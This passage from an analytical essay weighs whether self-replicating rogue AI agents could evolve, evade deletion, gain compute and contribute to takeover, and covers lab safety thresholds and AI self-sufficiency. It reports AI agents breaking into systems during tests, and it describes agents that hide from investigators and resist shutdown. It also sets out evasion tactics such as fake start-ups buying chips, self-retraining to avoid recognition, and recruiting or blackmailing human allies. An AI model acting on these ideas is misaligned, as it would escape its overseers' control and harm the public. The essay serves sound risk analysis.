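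So something has to make the copies different, and the difference has to be passed on. The easiest way is through text. An OpenClaw agent can edit its text files before it copies them, and the models in one of Zhou and Freeman's experiments improved by leaving notes for their successors. That was deliberate learning, which doesn't depend on some copies dying and could be much faster than natural selection. Notes can pass on a habit of lying to hosting companies as easily as a tip about installing software.

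Agents could also retrain their weights, but they would need data, spare chips and a way to tell whether the change had helped. Random damage to the weights would be much more likely to do nothing or break the model than to improve it. The population might instead be varied from the start because different people had launched different agents. Selection could then favour some over others, but it would stop once one type had taken over, unless new differences kept appearing.

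An agent may not reliably retain the tendencies its model acquires through retraining. It might switch to a better model as soon as a developer published one, and keep only its notes. The new model might behave quite differently, even with the same notes. The old model's acquired tendencies would be lost, and the developer's choices would once again have a large influence on the population.

Differential fitness is the easiest condition to satisfy, since agents that earn more or hide better will generally leave more copies. Its effects can still take a while to matter. Suppose one agent in a hundred steals, and thieves increase by 10 per cent a day while honest agents increase by 5 per cent. After a month, thieves make up only 4 per cent of the population, and they take just over three months to reach half. Removing most of the population early would therefore limit its evolution as well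 as its size, though thieves might be more likely to survive.

Hendrycks imagines AI systems evolving through several generations in minutes. Software that people or other AI systems are redesigning might change that quickly, but agents that have to pay for or break into each new machine would be slower. The agents in the earlier rental example, at ten days per copy, would go through about 36 generations a year. Palisade's chain averaged 54 minutes per copy, but its targets were prepared in advance. On household devices, Anthropic's estimated set-up times allow at most about 300 generations a year. That is still much faster than human evolution, but it would give people months to respond.

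### People choose too

Humans have a lot of influence over which AI systems spread. A developer can test a model before releasing it and withdraw one that deceives its users, and customers can stop paying for it. People have bred wolves into dogs that are mostly safe around children, so selection can make a dangerous species friendlier when people decide which animals reproduce. AI companies have more control than dog breeders because they can also edit the model directly.

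Hendrycks replies that people select AIs by what they can see, so they will keep one that only appears useful as well as one that is. It is hard to tell the difference when the AI knows more than they do. He also expects competition to push companies to cut corners on safety. He may be right about some companies, but this is a claim about how well people will govern AI, and he accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition he describes.

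People would have less influence over a population of rogue agents than over agents that companies own. They couldn't choose which rogue agents made copies, and they could delete only the ones they found. This would favour agents that were good at hiding, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. It is the best reason to think that evolution would matter more among rogue agents.

Defences would improve as well. When investigators discover how one agent hides, they can look for the same trick everywhere without waiting for a new generation. They can also use AI models, often better ones than the agents can afford. Rogue agents might therefore evolve only fast enough to keep up with defences, just as spammers have had to change their methods for decades without taking over email.

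It is also unclear that selection would make the agents more dangerous. Suppose a clever agent costs $2 an hour to run and earns $2.05, while a simpler one costs $1 and earns $1.10. If starting a copy costs the same for each, the simpler agent will multiply twice as fast. An agent that empties bank accounts may make a lot of money, but it gives the police a strong reason to look for it, so an agent that earns money legally and attracts little attention could outlast it. Selection favours whatever spreads in the conditions at hand, which might be a pest, like a rat, or something far worse. This leaves open whether selection would eventually produce agents capable of an AI takeover.

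### Replication without intelligence

Pure replication might look like grey goo. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that could build copies of themselves out of ordinary materials. If they escaped and had no natural enemies, they might consume the living world, an outcome people called grey goo. When Bostrom published the paperclip example, he thought the safest course was to build superintelligence with great care as soon as possible, partly because it could protect people from this kind of danger from advanced nanotechnology.

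Drexler illustrated the growth with a machine that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After ten hours there would be 68 billion of them, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they hadn't run out of raw materials long before. The machines wouldn't need to be clever or have a goal.

In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that a runaway replicator was very unlikely to arise by accident. A factory that builds things out of molecules doesn't need machines that can survive and reproduce on their own, any more than a car factory needs cars that can build other cars. Nobody would have a good reason to make such a machine, and an ordinary factory wouldn't turn into one by mistake. Someone could still build one on purpose, but Drexler and Phoenix were more worried about other weapons the technology might make possible.

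Their reassurance doesn't apply very well to AI. Developers have an obvious commercial reason to make agents that can earn money, rent servers and start copies, and software is easy to copy even if nobody designed it to replicate. In another respect, AI is much less dangerous than grey goo, because Drexler's machines would have built copies of themselves out of whatever they found, while an AI agent can run only on computers that already exist.

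| | Paperclip maximiser | Self-sustaining population | Grey goo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | One goal without limits | Competition with people for resources, and selection for agents that spread | Growth that uses up what living things need |
| Intelligence required | Far above human | Enough to get compute and install copies | None |
| Number of agents | One is enough | Perhaps thousands or millions | Trillions or more |
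| Speed | Perhaps days from human-level AI to superintelligence | May double in days or weeks, then levels off | Doubles every 17 minutes in Drexler's example |
| Why it copies itself | As a means to its goal, if copies help | On instruction or as a means at first, after which selection favours good copiers | Its designer built it to |

### Combining the dangers

A maximiser could also be a replicator. Bostrom noted in 2003 that making another copy of an AI costs almost nothing once the hardware is available, although he thought it might be more efficient to use all the computing power for one mind. Copies would protect a maximiser against losing any single machine and let it work in many places. But it would have reason to give every copy the same goal, since a copy with a different goal would use up metal that could have gone into paperclips.

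Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would protect its goal. If it cares only about paperclips, he argued, it can predict that changing its goal will lead to fewer of them, so it has a reason not to change. Gallow's results partly support him. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disagrees, arguing that giving up a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to it. If that is right, rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal, but a system might still keep it because of how its developers trained it.

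If a maximiser made sure that every copy kept its goal, there would be few differences for selection to act on, and the population would evolve slowly. So the more one explanation of why AI might turn against people applies, the less the other does. Slow evolution would be good if the first agent's only goal was to build websites for small hotels, but very bad if its goal required getting rid of people. A population that preserved its goals poorly would be less predictable. It might lose its founder's harmful goal, or gradually stop following a rule against fraud.

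A self-sustaining AI doesn't have to maximise anything. The agent that earns $250 a week and spends $168 might have instructions to keep itself running and do good work, so it would have no particular use for a thousand copies. Its developer could easily have told it to make as much money as possible instead, and then every spare dollar would be a reason to start another copy. The agent would have a modest version of the maximiser's problem without being a superintelligence. That would be a natural instruction for a business to give, so an AI that is both a replicator and a crude maximiser may be one of the more likely kinds to appear.

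## Would it be a point of no return towards AI takeover?

A population of rogue agents that nobody can delete might still be too weak to take control. Researchers disagree about whether it would stay weak. The best-known exchange on this question began in May 2024, when Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that we were approaching a point of no return.

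### Segerie's argument

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French safety organisation CeSIA, expects early replicators to be very dumb, and thinks people could stop them if they disrupted society too much. He worries about a later, fully adaptive kind that would resist shutdown and hide successfully, for example by retraining itself slightly so that investigators couldn't recognise its files. If AI reaches this stage, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will trigger an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control.

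He thinks people couldn't eradicate such an agent without sacrificing more than they would accept. The original model would already be circulating on file-sharing networks. Restarting every machine at the big cloud companies wouldn't be enough, because a copy could lie dormant on a home computer, or someone could download the model and launch it again. Shutting down the internet would eventually starve the cities, since the world's logistics depend on it. The agent could spread again if it survived in even one place. Selection would then push the surviving copies towards greater ability and stronger self-preservation, until they competed with people for energy and space.

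Segerie doesn't expect the first self-sustaining AI agents to kill everyone. He thinks people would lose control long before they went extinct, if they went extinct at all.

The 60 per cent estimate applies only if a fully adaptive agent gets loose. It is also a personal judgement, made without calculation, about something nobody has observed.

### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, argued that replication is not a very compelling danger in itself, because rogue agents would live at the fringes of society and constantly have to evade attempts to find them. To remain relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories improve their models, with far less compute. If they grew big enough to spend a lot of money, they would also have to fool the police.

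Meanwhile, companies and governments would be running millions of other AI systems and giving them sensitive work, including designing better AI. Some of these systems might be misaligned (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). Ngo finds these much more worrying than agents in hiding, because they could subvert important institutions from within.

His objection applies only to models of about human ability or slightly above. He thinks it would be terrible if a superintelligent system were replicating freely, since it could evade the police and improve itself in secret. So the two men could agree that a superintelligent replicator would be dangerous and still disagree about whether a population of weaker agents could turn into one.

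Another participant compared Ngo to a man who says a snake bite won't kill him because his hand grenade will, and then pulls the pin. A bigger danger doesn't make a smaller one harmless, but Ngo also makes the separate claim that a world able to deal with the bigger danger could easily deal with the smaller one.

Events in 2026 give some support to his view of where the danger lies. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reports that by August, Meta had disclosed a break-in during testing, similar to the ones by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The companies were running these models themselves, so the models didn't need to establish themselves elsewhere before breaking in. However, a break-in during a test falls far short of taking over an institution.

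Epiphanie Gedeon, who wrote the original post with Segerie, said the answer depends on whether the agents' abilities and ambitions level off or keep growing, and on how long a takeover would take. She was very unsure about the first and could imagine many scenarios in which the agents stagnate.

### Surviving is easier than taking control

Segerie is probably right that a fully adaptive population would be very hard to eradicate. One participant in the discussion thought that even rogue AIs of roughly human ability might survive a concerted effort to shut them down. They could pay people to buy graphics cards in shops, set up fake start-ups to order data-centre chips, and split into hundreds of cells with different security habits, so that finding one cell wouldn't expose the others. Another participant had rented three servers the week before, each with eight H100 chips, without any identity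 checks. But the first participant didn't claim that rogue AIs could get even 5 per cent of the world's graphics chips, or that the skills needed for survival would be enough for a takeover.

An AI can be impossible to delete and still be under human control in the ways that matter. Nobody could now delete every copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the open-weight model that copied itself across three continents in Palisade's test. This isn't a catastrophe, because a stored file does nothing until someone runs it and the model isn't very good at surviving. If people can keep the number of running copies low, they will have to keep policing them permanently, but they won't have lost control of their future.

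Humanity might not try to hunt down all autonomous AIs. One person in the discussion put the chance that it would at about 60 per cent, and knew of no law against an AI running by itself, provided it obeyed the other laws. If the first agents behaved like small companies and hurt nobody, people might take this as evidence that the worriers had been wrong. Segerie adds that people would resist rules against harmful agents because the rules would also get in the way of useful ones.

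Nairametrics' *OpenAI flags critical cybersecurity risk in AI model* (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, responded to the attack on Hugging Face by introducing an AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure. The act would let American authorities order the shutdown of AI systems that seriously threaten public safety. Such a law works best when a company runs the system. A rogue agent has no owner to obey the order, but its hosting company might comply if that company is in the United States and knows which customer to cut off.

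### Can a population in hiding keep up?

Suppose a rogue population has 1 per cent of a leading company's compute and tries to make up the difference by finding more efficient algorithms. If it triples its efficiency every year, it will match the company's present position in a little over four years. But if the company also triples its efficiency every year, the population will still be a hundred times behind. It would probably fall further behind, because testing new algorithms takes compute.

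Safety measures slow the companies down only slightly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs. A rogue population would avoid this cost, but that would only reduce a hundredfold disadvantage to about eighty-threefold.

The agents might not need to do their own research. Segerie replied to Ngo that open-source developers would do much of it for them by publishing ways to shrink models and run them across many machines. Agents could also download each new open-weight model. This would keep them close to the best public models, but never ahead of them, and the people hunting the agents could download the same models. Stealing a company's newest weights would let the agents catch up much faster, but they would need enough chips to run the stolen model, and the company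 would still have its own copy and data centres.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI can already do a good part of AI research. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so they need independent confirmation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

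If research is automated, a lack of human scientists will no longer hold rogue agents back. But AI companies will have automated researchers too, and many more chips to run them and test their ideas. Automation therefore won't help rogue agents catch up while the companies continue their research, though it would help them a great deal if the companies stopped.

Progress in small models has a similar effect. If small models improve as fast as Zhou and Freeman project, rogue agents will be able to do better work on cheaper machines. But the discoveries that improve small models usually improve large ones too, so by the time a home computer can run a model as capable as a person, the companies' best models may be far more capable. Rogue agents would become harder to cut off from compute, but they wouldn't become more powerful than their opponents.

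All of this depends on people using the better models for defence. Some sceptics of the danger expect that rogue agents will never hold more than 1 per cent of the compute used to run AI models, because owners of valuable chips will notice theft and use advanced AI to prevent it. They acknowledge exceptions, such as companies that neglect their security. Many businesses and hospitals neglect theirs today, although repairing known flaws doesn't require advanced AI. Even 1 per cent would not be trivial. If half of the 15 million H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate were running models, 1 per cent of that compute would be the equivalent of 75,000 H100s.

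### What if the laboratories slow down?

Ngo's argument depends on the companies continuing to improve their models. If people became alarmed enough to pause AI development, the rogue population in the example above could close its hundredfold gap in just over four years, or perhaps eight if its research progressed half as fast.

Another participant in the discussion thought this was the main reason to worry about rogue AIs, but agreed with Ngo that they aren't a very compelling danger in themselves. An AI company is easier to track and shut down because it needs human employees, whereas rogue AIs with some skill in machine learning would do their own research. This participant guessed that having powerful AIs in the wild might reduce the chance of success of a serious attempt to slow AI development by a fifth, for example from 50 to 40 per cent.

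Ngo replied that a world able to pause AI development could also easily restrict rogue agents. He imagined the United States and China racing to invent a weapon far worse than nuclear bombs, which would make North Korea's weapons programme a side issue. If the two powers became willing to stop racing, China could press North Korea to stop as well. The other participant accepted that this would reduce the risk but didn't think it would remove it.

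How well the same measures would work on both problems depends on the details of the pause. An international agreement to inspect every site with more than 10,000 advanced chips would catch a company training a leading model, but it would miss a hundred hidden sites with a hundred chips each, which together hold 10,000. Training a large model across so many sites would be slow and awkward, but the agents might have years to do it. Registering the buyers of small quantities of chips as well would leave the agents with far fewer, but it would also require checking many innocent customers.

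The effect of the pause also depends on what it forbids. If companies can't train more powerful models but can still use the ones they have, defenders keep their advantage at first. If the pause also takes the best existing models out of use, defenders may be no better equipped than the rogue agents.

Rogue AIs could even prevent a pause, because its opponents could argue that responsible developers mustn't stop while criminals' machines carry on. That would be partly true, and the public would find it hard to judge how far. A self-sustaining population could therefore bring a point of no return closer even if it could never take over itself, because it would weaken one way people might keep control of more powerful AI.

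### Would numbers make up for weakness?

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could defeat humanity without being superintelligent if there were enough of them. Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to pay for more hardware.

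He assumes for the sake of argument that these systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons they might do so to other essays. His argument covers only what the systems could achieve if they tried.

A population of escaped agents would start far smaller, because the several hundred million copies in Karnofsky's calculation run on computing power that a company assembled to train a leading model. In his main scenario, people make most of the copies because AI labour is profitable. So his calculation supports Ngo's fear of officially deployed systems at least as much as Segerie's fear of escaped ones. Karnofsky also thinks a world in which people make few AIs may be more dangerous in many ways, because a single rogue system could copy itself with little competition for server space.

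Escaped agents could still be useful to AIs in official use. If people realised that the AIs working for them were planning a revolt, they could shut down or attack the sites that held most of the servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks AIs planning a takeover would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could operate safely. Human allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names, in return for money or a promise of better treatment once AIs were in charge, or because the AIs were blackmailing them. The AIs could later gather enough weapons and supporters at the headquarters to make governments reluctant to attack it, as many small countries have done.

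It is easy to imagine a landlord renting a warehouse to an AI without sharing its goals, or even knowing that the tenant is an AI. It is much less clear that AIs in official use would join a revolt. The systems of different companies and governments might keep each other in check, but Karnofsky argues that this balance of power won't help if the AIs have goals different from ours and would rather cooperate with each other.

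The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated, but they came from one company and were taking the same test. We can't tell from their cooperation whether an AI guarding a bank's computers would help a stranger's agent looking for a computer to run on.

A conspiracy also becomes more likely to be exposed as it grows. Suppose rogue agents approach 100 AIs in official use, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting them. If the AIs decide independently, the chance that none reports the rogue agents is only 13 per cent. But if they are all copies of one model, they may well make the same decision. This gives companies a reason to use several different models for important work, particularly when one model is checking another.

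### Why replication lost its place as a safety threshold

Ngo thinks researchers introduced replication mainly as a benchmark, since it is easier to measure than the dangerous abilities that tend to accompany it. He thinks others then mistook it for a threat model, meaning an account of how AI would cause harm. He adds that "Paul" (almost certainly Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre that ARC Evals was part of) told him he regretted how much people were treating replication as a threat in its own right.

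A benchmark of this kind is more informative when a model fails. A model that can't rent a server and keep it running is unlikely to carry out an expert hacking campaign by itself. Passing shows less, because the tasks are fairly easy. Ngo first said that most people could do the tasks involved in buying compute, then agreed that an agent would probably need to be a decent software engineer. Even a failure is reassuring only about AIs that operate alone, because a model that can't sustain itself could still do serious damage inside a company that gave it broad access and few controls.

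Anthropic and OpenAI both used to treat replication as a threshold for stricter safety measures. The table is based on OpenAI's own documents and, for Anthropic, a summary by Air and colleagues. ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a stricter set of safeguards.

| Date | Company | Consequence if a model could replicate by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | Anthropic | ASL-3 safeguards |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | No further development unless safeguards reduced the risk |
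| 2024 | Anthropic | A "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require ASL-3 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | More research, and possibly a new threshold later |
| 2026 | Anthropic | None under the ASL-3 thresholds, which no longer mention it |

In 2023, OpenAI's view was close to Segerie's. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave the highest risk rating, Critical, to any model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction. OpenAI explained that such a model would be very hard to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

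By April 2025, OpenAI had split its old model autonomy category into three. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps AI self-improvement among the "Tracked Categories", whose thresholds require safeguards, because a rapid acceleration in AI research could be new, hard to follow and impossible to remedy. It makes replication a "Research Category" because the threat models for replication were "not yet sufficiently mature".

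OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure it and identify a plausible causal path from it to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be impossible with older tools, and either immediate or without a feasible remedy. If Segerie is right that nobody could get rid of a fully adaptive agent, such an agent might easily meet the last requirement. It is less clear how an agent that survives would go on to cause severe harm, and Ngo disputes this step.

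The new category is also narrower than the old one, covering only replication that causes severe harm without the help of capabilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. An agent that sustained itself by hacking would therefore come under the cybersecurity rules, which can be strict. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model that could spread by breaking into computers might trigger safeguards even though replication has no threshold of its own.

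Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the change was a mistake. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he argues that a company which defends only against moves it can describe in detail is doomed to fail, especially when the danger is autonomous replication. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes other parts of the document but calls the Research Categories a good addition. Mowshowitz has a point, since people are bad at predicting what a clever opponent will do. But a company also needs a threshold to decide when to act, and an ability that is common among fairly harmless models would make a poor one.

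The companies' decisions are weak evidence about how dangerous replication is, partly because the companies have a commercial interest in having fewer thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still counts the wider problem of being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model as a risk to be assessed. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its main safety document. Replication might therefore regain a threshold.

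### Losing control without an escape

People could also lose control gradually, even if every AI stayed where its owner had put it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does more of these things, institutions will have less reason to take care of people.

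Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages and 10 per cent from companies that run AI. It loses a lot of money if its citizens are too ill or badly educated to work. If the two figures were reversed, it could neglect most of its citizens and lose little revenue. It might also listen more to the AI companies, whose advice would tend to favour more use of AI. All this could happen without any AI system rebelling or concealing anything, and the economy might be growing quickly throughout.

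The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive risk involves an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing power. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, which weaken society until it collapses irreversibly after a shock it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh describes institutions that become fragile, while the institutions Kulveit and colleagues describe may work very well but no longer serve people.

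Rogue agents would fit Kasirzadeh's account quite well. Through years of fraud and damage to computer systems, they could leave a country less able to cope with a war or a financial crisis, even if they never became powerful. They would be one source of weakness among several, so removing them would reduce the danger but not eliminate it.

Kulveit and colleagues' account applies more naturally to self-copying agents that companies own. A company might let its agent rent more servers when business is good, start copies of itself to save the engineers trouble, and learn from whatever earns the most. The managers could still switch it off, so regulators would have no obvious moment to intervene. The agents would have to deceive, bribe or blackmail the managers to become powerful against their wishes. But the managers might also leave the agents running simply because they were profitable.

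One objection is that AIs which faithfully served their owners could warn them about this process and help them resist it. People would also still have votes, and many would own shares in the companies that benefited. The main difficulty is competition, because a company or country that kept people in charge even though this was more expensive might lose business to one that didn't. Societies have sometimes solved problems like this, for instance by banning child labour although it was profitable, but they did so when employers still needed adult workers and governments still needed soldiers and taxpayers. If people wait until they are no longer needed in these roles, they may keep the legal right to change course but have little power to make anyone comply.

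## Could AI systems survive without people?

An AI agent that pays its own server bills indirectly pays for the work of electricians, miners and chip makers. If everyone died, its savings would be worthless because nobody could accept them. An agent that stole its compute would have the same problem, since hijacked machines stop working when the power fails.

An AI population that killed everyone would therefore eventually shut down, unless it had already replaced these people or could do so before too much broke. The self-sufficient AI population Ajeya Cotra describes would avoid this, because it could keep copying itself without people.

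### What self-sufficiency requires

Being able to do people's work isn't enough to make AI systems self-sufficient as Cotra defined the term in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. AI systems might be able to run power stations through robots while companies still employed people to do it. If those people were gone, the grid might fail before the AIs could build the robots they needed.

Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair and replace their equipment. To grow, they could at first make their code more efficient and fit more copies on the same chips. Once they could gain no more that way, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build power stations. Eventually they would also need substitutes for materials that ran out, and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

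No industry is close to this. A later post on Planned Obsolescence points out that removing all the people from any major sector would still cut its output to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farmers far more productive, but they produce nothing without farmers. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines could produce anything by themselves. An industry reaches "parity" when losing its AIs would slow it more than losing its people, and "supremacy" when it would produce more if the people left.

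AI systems that can make their own chips might still not be self-sufficient. Suppose an AI population runs on 15 million chips that last six years each, so it needs 2.5 million new ones a year to stay the same size. If the machines could make only a million a year without human help, the population would shrink until it had six million chips, and it would shrink further if the factories were also wearing out.

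### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance that it happens within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They explain their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk.

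Lee's main reason is that physical technology has repeatedly spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier, he had visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches, and concluded that such robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots aren't everywhere, even though they needed no big breakthrough. Self-driving cars were also slow to spread. Ten years ago, Waymo's software already handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

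Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, as self-driving cars were. If she is right, rapid progress in AI would bring useful robots sooner, and past delays would be a poor guide to future progress. Her forecast assumes that AI systems will become much more intelligent overall while companies automate physical work and software at the same time. She expects AI research itself to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs could then learn to operate mines and chip factories from far less data than today's systems need.

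Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens between AI gaining those abilities and having enough bodies to control.

### Hands that work and robots that last

Lee doubts that any current robot can handle objects as well as a person. Picking something up without crushing it takes precise force, and a human hand has many touch sensors to help. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, supports this view in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He writes that the most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Nobody has managed to make jointed fingers that are robust, strong and long-lasting enough for industrial work.

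Companies such as Tesla and Figure are trying to teach robots dexterity by showing them videos of people's hands. Brooks objects that a video records movement but not force or touch. Folding a towel requires little of either, but many other jobs require more. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match human workers at manual jobs, for less money, within decades. Investors are putting billions of dollars into humanoids anyway, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune.

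Brooks has a financial interest in the matter, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment. He also expects plenty of humanoid robots within fifteen years, though he thinks they will look like neither today's models nor people. An AI population would not need its robots to look like either. Lee himself suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

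Durability may be the harder problem. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, whereas a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week. The number of robots at work depends on how long they last as well as on how many factories make:

working robots = robots made per year × years each one lasts

If factories make three million robots a year and each lasts ten years, the fleet will eventually reach 30 million. If each lasts a week and nobody can repair it, the fleet will never exceed about 58,000.

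Robots' short working lives also weaken the economic case for them. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. But if it broke down every week, it would save only about $5,000 between breakdowns, and any repair costing more than that would wipe out the savings. Lee expects companies to go on pairing simpler robots with people for most tasks. A machine bolted to the floor can do 90 per cent of the job if someone brings it the parts.

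### How quickly could factories make enough?

Cotra asked Lee whether, if robots had bodies as good as ours and production was doubling every year, we should simply extrapolate the trend. He agreed that manufacturing costs fall fairly predictably once production gets going, but not that repairs would become easier at a predictable rate. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

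*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. The table shows how long it would take to reach ten million a year from that starting point if production keeps doubling at a steady rate.

| Production doubles every | Time to reach ten million a year | Year reached |
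|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 years | About 2030 |
| 9 months | 7 years | About 2032 |
| 12 months | 9.3 years | About 2034 |
| 24 months | 18.6 years | About 2044 |

The current trend would strongly support Cotra's forecast if it continued, but Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend. Fast growth is easy when starting from a few hundred robots, and most customers have bought humanoids for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work.

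They also found that the scarcest robot parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Current world output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly.

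If robots became able to do most manual work and demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. At ten million a year, making 100 million robots would take another ten years, roughly Lee's timetable. But Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and factory workers do the work, and largely set aside robots that help build more robots. If robots can help, Lee's timetable is probably too slow.

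So manufacturing wouldn't rule out self-sufficiency by 2036 if capable, durable robots arrived in the next few years, but it might well do so if they didn't arrive until 2034. The underlying disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about when those robots will arrive, which we can't work out from the figures.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Much of this isn't in any book, so an AI that killed these people would lose it.

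Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on this knowledge while the workers are still around, because automating their jobs is profitable. She adds that even if some of that knowledge is missing, a very capable AI could study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure chip factories would gain much from replacing their workers, since most of the routine work is probably automated already. Clara Collier, who conducted the interview, pointed out that a shortage of trained people makes it hard to build more factories, and Cotra added that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, isn't expanding fast enough to meet demand. So there is a strong incentive to capture what the workers know. But that incentive would be strongest for the most valuable steps, and one missing skill can stop a whole production line.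 Trial and error also takes time, which an AI would have only if its existing chips kept working.

### A mine in Chile

AI systems running chip factories without people would still need chemicals, spare parts and machine tools from thousands of suppliers, each with suppliers of its own. Companies have less reason to automate a small valve maker than a chip factory. Collier asked how AI could take over all of this, and Cotra answered that it would need general-purpose robots, not a special machine for each job. She compared these robots to language models, which learned to write essays, hold conversations and write code at around the same time because their training was so broad.

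Lee's examples of the work such robots would have to do include climbing telephone poles to replace cables, crawling under buildings to connect them, and dealing with whatever goes wrong at a mine in Chile. Robots might do 99 per cent of the work at each place, but the work would still stop if nobody were there to do the rest.

However, AI systems could probably survive with simpler supply chains than today's, which companies designed to be cheap at large scale, not simple. An AI population that didn't have to compete on price could make chips with slower, simpler machines, or keep using old chips for longer. It also wouldn't need the parts of the economy that produce food, clothes and holidays. Running this smaller economy would still be far beyond what robots can do now.

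### Could microscopic machines provide a shortcut?

Cotra can also imagine AI systems becoming self-sufficient without large numbers of humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to reproduce themselves. Planned Obsolescence suggests that AI systems might eventually run inside machines like bacteria, which copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

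Lee agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it might take decades. He compares robots with aeroplanes, which are in some ways much more sophisticated than birds, but nobody can build a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and lands on a branch. The human body may similarly depend on a kind of technology we don't have.

Bacteria prove that microscopic machines can reproduce from simple materials, but not that such machines could run an AI model or repair an electrical transformer. Cotra argues only that it is hard to justify a very low probability that the shortcut would work, given how little we know about what a superintelligence could invent. That seems fair, but it also means that no evidence about present-day robots could settle the question.

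### People wearing earpieces

AI systems might still need some people long after they stop needing most of them. Cotra describes a weaker milestone, in which unskilled workers with cameras on their heads and earpieces in their ears do whatever physical work an AI tells them to do. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

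Cotra thinks millions of robots might need only thousands of people to help them, but Lee thinks they would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs are so scattered.

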